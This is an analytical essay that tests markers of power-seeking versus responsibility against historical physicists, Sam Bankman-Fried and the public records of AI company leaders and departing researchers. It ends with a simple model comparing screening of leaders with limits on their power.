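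### Three physicists and the bomb

Better tests come from people who helped build a dangerous technology and later lost something by opposing how others used it. In early 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned the Germans had given up their attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving.

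Rotblat gave up his place on the project privately and for an ethical reason, which fits one of the strongest markers of responsibility. But he also had a university post in Liverpool to return to, and he wanted to search for his wife, who was trapped in Poland and did not survive the war. The fullest account of his reasons is an essay he published forty years later, in 1985.

Rotblat's later work makes the ethical explanation more convincing. He moved from nuclear physics to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He continued this work for the rest of his life. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995, but nobody could have expected that in 1944.

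Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, wrote that many scientists stayed out of scientific curiosity or because they hoped the bomb would save American lives, and that only a minority feared for their careers. Staying is therefore not enough to show that someone sought power. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb.

Andrei Sakharov had far more to lose. He worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs from 1948, and the state made him a full member of its Academy of Sciences at 32 and gave him its highest honours. He believed a balance of power with the United States would make war less likely. In the late 1950s he calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people, and he began to argue against unnecessary tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rebuked him for this in 1961. Sakharov still went on to help build the largest bomb ever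 tested.

In 1968 Andrei Sakharov's essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the Soviet authorities removed him from secret work. The next year he gave away most of his savings, about 139,000 roubles, largely for a cancer hospital and the Red Cross, though he later regretted the gift. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government stripped him of his awards and sent him into internal exile without a trial. He remained in exile for almost seven years.

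Anyone who judged Sakharov by consistency alone would misjudge him, because he changed from a trusted weapons designer into a dissident. He changed his mind after seeing evidence about fallout, and the state took away nearly everything it could from him as a result. Soviet officials often blamed his second wife, Elena Bonner, for his politics, but he wrote the 1968 essay before they met. He held a privileged position for twenty years before he lost it, and an observer in 1955 would have seen only a successful man who served a dictatorship.

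Leo Szilard seems inconsistent too, because he first urged the American government to look into building an atomic bomb and then tried to restrain its use. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists signed it, but Truman probably never saw it.

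Both campaigns make sense if Szilard's main concern was the danger of the bomb. The facts had changed between them, and the second did not help his career. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, already distrusted him enough to have drafted an order in 1942 to intern him. After the war Szilard moved into biology and kept working on arms control.

The marker about courting the powerful would count against Szilard. He pursued presidents and their advisers, and in 1960 he secured a long private meeting with Khrushchev. His requests are more informative than his contacts, because he nearly always wanted a change of policy and rarely a position for himself.

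None of the three controlled the weapons they helped create. Sakharov recalled that after a successful test in 1955 he proposed a toast, hoping that such devices would never explode over cities. A marshal replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should build the weapons and leave their use to others. All three gave up or risked only limited power, so their cases are weak evidence of how they would have acted if they could have decided how the weapons were used.

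### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried showed several of the markers of responsibility before a jury convicted him of fraud. As a student he adopted the idea of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate most of the money. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and said he would give away almost all of his fortune. In 2022 his foundation's Future Fund committed roughly $160 million to causes that included AI safety. Journalists often mentioned his Toyota Corolla, his cheap clothes and the beanbag he slept on.

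In November 2022 FTX customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. Alameda had been using their deposits for investments, loans and other spending. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He testified that he had made serious mistakes but had not meant to defraud anyone. He appealed, and he has argued that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers.

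His frugality was weak evidence from the start. He lived with colleagues in a Bahamas penthouse that cost about $30 million, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he had swapped a luxury car for the Corolla because it was better for his image. The pledge was easy to reverse, since he kept control of the money until he gave it away. The donations he did make looked expensive, but prosecutors said that customers' money had paid for many of them. If so, those donations cost him nothing and fail Spence's condition for a costly signal. Outsiders could not have known where the money came from without seeing the accounts.

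Bankman-Fried's loyalty to one cause was also a misleading sign of responsibility. He had talked about earning to give for roughly a decade and did not switch to a more fashionable cause. But earning to give gave him a reason to become as rich as possible, so sticking to it did not require him to give up anything a power-seeker would want.

Other signs were better. He spent heavily on politicians of both parties while lobbying over how to regulate his industry. FTX had no effective board, so nobody inside could overrule him. Time magazine reported in 2023 that several people who left Alameda in 2018 had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about his conduct, including dishonesty. Some who heard the warnings took them for an ordinary quarrel at a young company, which was possible at the time. But the warnings came from people who had worked closely with him before he was famous,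 so observers should have given them more weight than the Corolla.

Sam Bankman-Fried may not have been a power-seeker in the sense used here. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their total consequences, and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. He also said in a 2022 interview that he would repeatedly accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. After ten rounds, the expected value would be about 22% higher, but the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840. Someone who really thinks this way could want money only for good causes and still be dangerous with it.

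There is also evidence that Bankman-Fried was insincere about his charitable aims. Ellison said he gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president, and after FTX collapsed he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later said he had meant corporate public relations, not his charitable aims. If he was sincere, the markers were roughly right about his motive, but they misled anyone who assumed that a good motive meant he would handle other people's money honestly. If he was insincere, the markers were wrong about his motive too.

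### The problem of hindsight

Choosing cases by how they ended can make a useless marker look informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wealthy founders pledge their fortunes to charity, and that 5% of those who pledge and 5% of those who don't later commit fraud. Then 5 pledgers and 45 others commit fraud, and knowing whether a founder pledged doesn't help predict it. But fraud by someone who pledged makes a better story, and a reader who hears only about those five may conclude that pledges are a warning sign. Someone who reads only admiring biographies of the other 95 may conclude that pledges are a sign of honesty.

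Knowing the ending also changes how people interpret earlier behaviour. People took Bankman-Fried's untidy hair as a sign that he didn't care about status, then reinterpreted it as manipulation after FTX collapsed in 2022. If Germany had turned out to be close to a bomb, historians might remember Rotblat for deserting the Manhattan Project at the worst moment, even though his information and reasons would have been the same.

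The subjects also supplied much of the evidence. Rotblat and Sakharov wrote their own accounts, Petrov gave interviews, Bacon's side of the story comes largely from his letters, and Watt's son worked hard to promote his father's reputation. These accounts may be true, but people rarely publish episodes that make them look bad. Sakharov's regret about his donation is more credible than most of this evidence because it doesn't improve his image.

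Records made before the outcome was known help with both problems. In July 1945, before anyone had used the atomic bomb, managers at Szilard's Chicago laboratory asked 150 of its scientists what to do with it. 15% chose to use it in whatever way the military thought most effective, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance for Japan to surrender. The wording was vague, and a "military demonstration" could mean an attack. Even so, the poll shows that many of Szilard's colleagues shared some of his doubts, and that he stood out more for his willingness to campaign than for his opinion.

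Polls like this are rare, and they don't correct for who becomes famous. These seven men left enough evidence for historians or a court to examine, but engineers who quietly refused a promotion, or who held a small amount of power for thirty years without misusing it, mostly left none.

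## The public record of AI company leaders and of those who left

The LessWrong commenter who proposed the markers also gave impressions of four people. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival he founded with other former OpenAI staff. The commenter thought both men intended to gain global power and influence, and that Altman especially put power before responsibility. The commenter had a weak impression that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants power less than the others do, and thought Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had historically come much closer to putting responsibility first.

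The commenter gave no evidence for these impressions. A lawsuit, company documents and several resignations provide some, but much of it comes from people who were suing, competing with or defending one another.

### The struggle for control of OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as its main early funder. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, from court records, an email from that May in which Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing the technology, so someone other than Google should develop it first. A nonprofit would hold it for the world, and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. Altman was already combining a public mission with private rewards before OpenAI existed, so his later support for a for-profit company is less of a reversal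 than it looks. The email doesn't show whether the mission or the rewards mattered more to him.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Musk was suing it. It had reason to choose emails that made him look bad, though the most revealing one also appears in the court records.

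According to a message from his associate Shivon Zilis, Musk was nearly immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. Once the board grew to sixteen members, he would have 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

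The details made this promise less secure, because each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On that wording, any two of Musk's appointees could have kept a newcomer off the board, so the loss of his majority depended partly on people he had chosen. The other founders could have blocked newcomers too. Musk expected the question never to matter, because in his experience boards of good, smart people rarely fight over a single vote.

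On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Musk had said that he didn't want such control and hated being a chief executive, but also that he needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They thought he might change his mind once the company came close to its goal, even if he was telling the truth about what he wanted then. Because people can change their minds in this way, their present motives are an unreliable guide to what they will do later.

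They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because his stated reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed and they did not understand why it was so important to him. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They then criticised themselves, writing that they had not pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years influence them.

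Musk ended the talks the same day. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, and that otherwise he would be a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

This email is unusually useful evidence about AI leaders because it was private, it dates from before anyone knew how valuable OpenAI would become, and its writers admitted something unflattering about themselves. But they were negotiating over who would run the company, so they had reasons to find fault with both candidates. The published replies don't answer their questions to Altman.

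A responsibility-driven person might have asked for the same terms as Musk out of fear of what others would do with the technology. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He also gave OpenAI $38 million and, according to OpenAI, turned down several later offers of shares. OpenAI's explanation is that he has a compulsion to control the company, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. His departure from the board in February 2018 fits both readings, because he had no reason to stay if he wanted only control, and no reason to keep funding the project if he thought it would fail without him.

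### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss him, signed the letter and said he regretted his part.

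This is close to the case Wei Dai worried about, in which chief executives fight their boards for the sake of a mission. Someone who cared mainly about safe AI might have returned to stop the company from falling apart, particularly if most of its staff were about to join Microsoft with no nonprofit above them. Someone who cared mainly about power would also have returned, and would have wanted to replace the directors who had removed him. The return is therefore weak evidence of motive. It would be more informative to know what Altman asked for in the negotiations, and whether he would have accepted a board that kept the directors he had fallen out with.

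A law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman said he had learned from the experience and should have handled a disagreement with a director with "more grace and care".

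In 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She said he was not telling the truth, Harrison Dupré reports. Lying about this would be serious for anyone who claims to put safety first. But Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Altman may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. Messages between Altman and the lawyers from that week would show whether he did.

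Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI seems to point the other way. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in the company and did the job because he loved it. He received none in its 2025 restructuring either. Most founders in his position would have billions of dollars in stock. But he was already rich, with a fortune that SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* puts at over $3.5 billion. He has also invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed working with OpenAI, although he left its board in March 2026 because of those discussions. Refusing equity is fairly good evidence that he doesn't run OpenAI for the salary and shares. It doesn't help much in judging whether he wants control, because he had control without owning shares.

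### The change of corporate structure

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that limited how much investors could earn. On 28 October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Employees' capped profit shares became ordinary equity, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). OpenAI says it needed the capital and that its nonprofit still controls the company. Musk says OpenAI's leaders enriched themselves at a charity's expense.

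Both motives predict most of this. A person who believed safe AGI required billions of dollars would look for a structure that could raise that much, and so would a person who wanted to be rich. Removing the caps is somewhat more revealing because it benefited shareholders, but investors could have demanded it as a condition of investing.

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, benefited more than almost anyone. He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). He had once planned to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did (The Indian Express, *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*). In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his own family office, then worth $10 million. An adviser to Musk wrote at the time that this might make Brockman more loyal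 to Altman. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman whether he was loyal, he said he wouldn't put it quite like that.

Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's private journal, including a 2017 entry in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had picked fragments that mean something different in context. The entry is credible evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, because he wasn't writing for an audience. It is weaker evidence of what he did about it, since people also write down temptations to resist them. Many founders of successful technology companies, including some who cared about the product from the start, own shares worth far more than they put in.

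In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would work with them on acceptable terms. This offer is better evidence of responsibility than a general statement of good intentions, because a power-seeker would want to keep both the equity and the protection from being fired. But they made the offer to secure a partner they badly wanted, and they never had to carry it out.

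### Musk's lawsuit and xAI

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove both men from their positions, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the company pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit arm. He would not have received that money, as you'd expect from someone trying to protect a charity, but the remedies would also have severely weakened a competitor to his own company.

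On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted their finding. The jurors never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict doesn't prove either side's motives. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the outcome a calendar technicality and maintained that the two men had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

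The case isn't over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the proceedings, reports that the case has a second phase, on competition law, and that the judge appointed a mediator in July. Musk had said he would appeal the first result but had not filed a notice of appeal when the review was published.

At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and didn't care about the things Altman had thought he cared about. Musk testified that he had been a fool to give them "free funding to create a startup". Each described someone who had claimed to care about a mission and then pursued something else. According to a filing by OpenAI, Musk asked Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman proposed that both sides drop their claims, Musk wrote that "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". The judge did not admit the exchange as evidence.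 If the account is accurate, the message suggests anger or a negotiating tactic, and any anger could have come from believing the cause was betrayed or from losing something Musk wanted for himself.

Musk's founding of his AI company, xAI, is a better test of the commenter's favourable impression of him. Musk has warned since at least 2014 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause AI if he could, but a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build a safer kind, one that was curious about the universe.

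This account is coherent and nearly the same as Altman's 2015 argument that the technology was coming anyway and that someone better should build it. But a six-month pause would not have hurt Musk and might have helped him, because xAI had no model to pause and needed time to catch up. The letter is therefore weak evidence that he would have accepted limits on himself.

xAI's later actions are more informative. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation by May 2024, within about ten weeks of when Musk first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. In October 2026, New York's city council asked AI companies to send witnesses to a hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after the threat of a subpoena. Musk's AI business, by then part of SpaceX, did not appear, and the council's speaker said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according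 to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The change of legal status may have been technical, and companies resist subpoenas for many reasons, but both acts weaken the claim that responsibility comes first.

The commenter had said only that Musk was *historically* closer to putting responsibility first. His donations and early warnings give that some support, but his terms in 2017 count against it. If his priorities changed later, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was money, rivalry or despair about other developers.

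### Anthropic's founders

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several colleagues. He has said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic's founders presented it as a company that would put safety first and show other companies how to do the same.

Anthropic's founders gave up senior positions at OpenAI and equity that would later have been worth a great deal. But founding a company also gave them more control than they had before. Critics add that they had done more than almost anyone to speed up the field. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible while holding back their release, to allow time to make them safe. His critics reply that the results alerted competitors, which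 defeated the purpose. If they are right, the mistake could have come from ambition or from sincere overconfidence, and the harm would be similar.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is a larger share than most rich people promise, and because the pledge is public, breaking it would be embarrassing. Still, a founder with $7 billion would have $1.4 billion left, which is more than the commenter's example of unconstrained power. The founders can also change their minds until they give the money away. Most importantly, the pledge covers their wealth, not their control of the company. It would count for more if they had irrevocably transferred their shares along with the voting rights.

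Anthropic's change to its own safety promise is harder to judge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

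Here Anthropic gave up a specific, dated commitment just as it was becoming harder to keep, which is a warning sign under the consistency marker. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the 2023 policy already allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor pulling ahead. Critics can answer that ordinary commercial rivals were always going to exist, and that a promise to stop means little if it lapses when someone else is close behind. Competitors' progress is new evidence, but it was also predictable in the market Anthropic chose to enter. Minutes or emails showing what persuaded the leaders, and whether anyone made sacrifices to try to keep the promise, would help more than either argument.

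Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Musk supported slowing down, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). Since all three endorsed the idea, their endorsements can't help anyone tell them apart.

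The essay is also more consistent with the February policy than it first appears, because both are based on the view that one company's pause does little good and a shared one might do a lot. It could have been damage control, since it appeared four days after a researcher's widely read resignation from Anthropic. A slowdown would also protect whichever company is ahead. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting the evaluators. Whether they can publish findings that hurt the company will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay is.

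Amodei has said he is deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and people are making decisions about AI. When an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had. This is easy to say, and he continues to make the decisions. But someone who disliked the situation and thought that leaving would make it worse would also say this.

### Hassabis and oversight within Google

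Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He has said he wanted Google's computing power so he could concentrate on research. The founders also asked Google to ban military uses of the technology and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google agreed but never disclosed who sat on the board or what the board did.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, stayed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put him in charge of the combined lab.

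Hassabis's attempts fit the commenter's impression that he wants power less than the others do, since he tried to put his most important technology under someone else's authority. Another possible explanation is that he wanted the greater freedom that independence from Google would have given DeepMind's founders. An independent board that could overrule both Google and Hassabis would be good evidence of responsibility, while one that could overrule only Google would look much more like a bid for control. The draft terms from the negotiations could settle this if they specify who would have appointed the board and whether it could dismiss him.

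Brockman testified that Musk asked at a dinner in 2015 whether the others thought Hassabis was evil. An email from Sutskever and Brockman shows that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". All three were competing with Hassabis or about to, and they cited nothing he had done as evidence.

Hassabis's later record is mixed. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, he co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind as the international situation worsened, or he may have given way to an employer whose resources he needed. Either way, he lost the two main protections he had asked for in 2014 and kept a job with far more influence than he had then. He might reasonably think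 a successor would care less about safety.

### What the people who left gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. *OpenAI exodus*, an account of departures from the company that spring, reports that he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited them from acknowledging that it existed.

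Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued that equity at roughly $1.7 million. He told LessWrong readers that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, that he wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it, and that media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied.

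After Piper's report in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company. Vox then published documents that bore his signature and gave the company similar powers. Chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't show that he knew. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept his.

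His choice is just as informative after the reversal, because it depended on what he expected to lose at the time. He could have left quietly with the money. He might have refused in the hope of becoming a well-known critic, which he did become, but that would have been a strange gamble for a power-seeker with most of his savings at stake.

Jacob Coxon's case is less clear than the headlines suggested. He spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to the headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity, but he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and his shares would not have started to vest until the sixth. He lost his salary and the stock he would have received by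 staying two more months, and he kept his equity from OpenAI.

Coxon didn't wait those two months, which is still evidence that he wasn't trying to get everything he could. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares. Coxon argued that he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose. He does stand to gain if OpenAI's rises, but he attacked OpenAI too and has called for a slowdown that would probably hurt it. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had raised his concerns with managers and considered moving to a safety role, but felt that even safety work there made him complicit in the race.

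According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon at first decided only to leave. His post had over 115 million views within two days, which nobody can plan on. A sceptic could still say that he exchanged an ordinary research job for fame. That reading will become somewhat more likely if he later accepts a well-paid role that depends on his reputation as a whistleblower, and less likely if he returns to obscure work.

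Coxon wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps justify pushing ahead, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence, though it was trying its best. If Coxon's account is accurate, the race continues partly because of people who sincerely feel responsible, which bears directly on Dai's original worry. Coxon had been at the company only briefly, and others there may see their reasons differently.

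Leaving an AI company is not always a sacrifice. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started another AI company, which investors soon valued in the billions. Jan Leike, who resigned the same week and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic. Both presented their departures as principled, but each moved to another job with substantial influence.

Being fired isn't the same marker either. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). If they knowingly risked their jobs to reveal a danger, that would be close to giving up power for ethical reasons, but not if they were careless or had other reasons. To tell, an outsider would have to know what they shared and with whom, and for now AI companies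 alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

### How sacrifice removes people from power

Kokotajlo and Coxon gave some of the strongest evidence of responsibility in this record, and by doing so they lost their influence inside the companies. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also lost their influence, whatever their motives were. They had used the one power they had over him, and when he returned they lost their board seats and their authority over him. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

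Resignations in protest can quickly change who is in charge of a company. Suppose a company has 500 responsibility-driven employees and 500 power-seekers. At each safety crisis, 20% of the remaining responsibility-driven employees resign in protest, and 5% of the remaining power-seekers leave for better offers. After four crises, about 205 responsibility-driven employees and 407 power-seekers are left. The responsibility-driven share has fallen from half to a third, although nobody's character has changed. A journalist who compared the company's conduct at the beginning and the end might well conclude that power had corrupted its staff.

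This selection effect makes the most reliable marker, a principled resignation, less useful for choosing leaders, because it can identify someone as trustworthy only after they have left the job. The company could try to rehire or promote such people, though it has little reason to want employees who have shown that they will leave and criticise it.

A person who wants to leave without losing influence can start a competing company, as Anthropic's founders and Sutskever did. This adds another competitor, and it looks the same as ambition from outside. Staying also preserves influence, but it provides almost no evidence of motive.

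People who leave an AI company keep some influence. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose OpenAI's exit agreement, which the company then changed for everyone. He and Coxon both testified at the New York hearing on 5 October 2026, as did Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher. Such public influence can change laws, but it can't stop a company from training a particular model next week, and a critic's inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

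One proposal before the New York council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations. This could persuade more people to come forward, and would protect those who can't afford to do what Kokotajlo did. It would also make speaking out weaker evidence of motive, because people who mainly want money would have a reason to do it too. The council would probably still be right to adopt the proposal, since it needs the information more than it needs to know why someone provided it.

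### The acts and what would clarify them

| Act | Marker it bears on | Reading if responsibility came first | Reading if power came first | Further record that would help decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk seeks initial control of OpenAI and leaves without it (2017–18) | Giving up or keeping control | He feared Google's lead and wanted clear direction | He wanted to be in charge or not take part | Whether he would have accepted a binding date for giving up his majority |
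| Musk signs a call for a pause and founds xAI (2023) | Consistency | He expected the pause to fail and wanted a safer alternative | The pause would have slowed his rivals | Whether xAI accepts a limit that costs it something |
| Altman takes no OpenAI equity | Declining money | The rewards don't interest him | He was already rich, and control didn't require shares | All his interests in companies that deal with OpenAI |
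| Altman returns after the board dismisses him (2023) | Giving up or keeping control | He wanted to stop the company from collapsing | He wanted to remove the people who could dismiss him | His terms for returning, and the full investigation report |
| OpenAI's for-profit arm drops its profit caps (2025) | Consistency | Safe AGI needed more capital | The change enriched its leaders | Whether the nonprofit ever overrules the company at a large cost |
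| Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic (2020–21) | Giving up position for ethical reasons | They could not make OpenAI careful enough | They wanted a company of their own | Messages from before they left about what would have made them stay |
| Anthropic's founders pledge 80% of their wealth | Declining money | They want the money to do good | The pledge earns trust and leaves them rich and in control | Irrevocable transfers that include voting rights |
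| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, and Amodei later calls for a shared slowdown (2026) | Consistency | Stopping alone would not help | The promise had become too expensive, and a slowdown protects the leaders | Internal debate about the change, and what the outside evaluators can publish |
| Hassabis seeks independent oversight of DeepMind (2014–21) | Giving up control | He wanted a check on himself as well as on Google | He wanted freedom from Google | Draft terms on who could dismiss him |
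| Kokotajlo refuses to sign OpenAI's exit agreement (2024) | Giving up money for ethical reasons | He wanted to be able to warn people | He was betting on a career as a critic | How he responds if his warnings turn out to be wrong |
| Coxon resigns before his Anthropic shares vest (2026) | Giving up money and position for ethical reasons | He could not take part in the race | He exchanged a research job for fame | The size of the grant he lost, and his work over the next two years |

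## Does motive change outcomes if power corrupts?

Dai asked whether a leader's original intentions make much difference if power corrupts most people. That depends on how much more often power-seekers abuse power than people who were first motivated by responsibility. A simple model, using only invented numbers, illustrates this.

### Screening and limits

Suppose that 30% of the candidates for a powerful position are responsibility-driven, and that 50% of the responsibility-driven candidates and 80% of the others would abuse great power. If nobody screens the candidates, 71% of the people who get the position will abuse its power.

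Now suppose 70% of the responsibility-driven candidates and 30% of the others pass a test of motive. Out of 100 candidates, 21 of each type pass. Half of those who pass are therefore responsibility-driven, and the rate of abuse among them all falls to 65%. A perfect test would lower it only to 50%. Limits that halved abuse by everyone would lower it to 35.5% without any test.

| Screening | Abuse without limits | Abuse with limits that halve it |
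| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71% | 35.5% |
| Imperfect test | 65% | 32.5% |
| Perfect test | 50% | 25% |

The value of a test follows a simple rule:

fall in abuse = rise in the responsibility-driven share × gap between the two types' rates of abuse

The imperfect test raises the responsibility-driven share of power holders by 20 percentage points. Without limits, the two types' abuse rates differ by 30 points, so the test reduces abuse by 6 points. If both types abused power equally often, even a perfect test would not reduce abuse. The gap may shrink over time. If 75% of the responsibility-driven holders and 80% of the others were abusing their power after ten years, the imperfect test would reduce abuse by only 1 point and a perfect test by 3.5.

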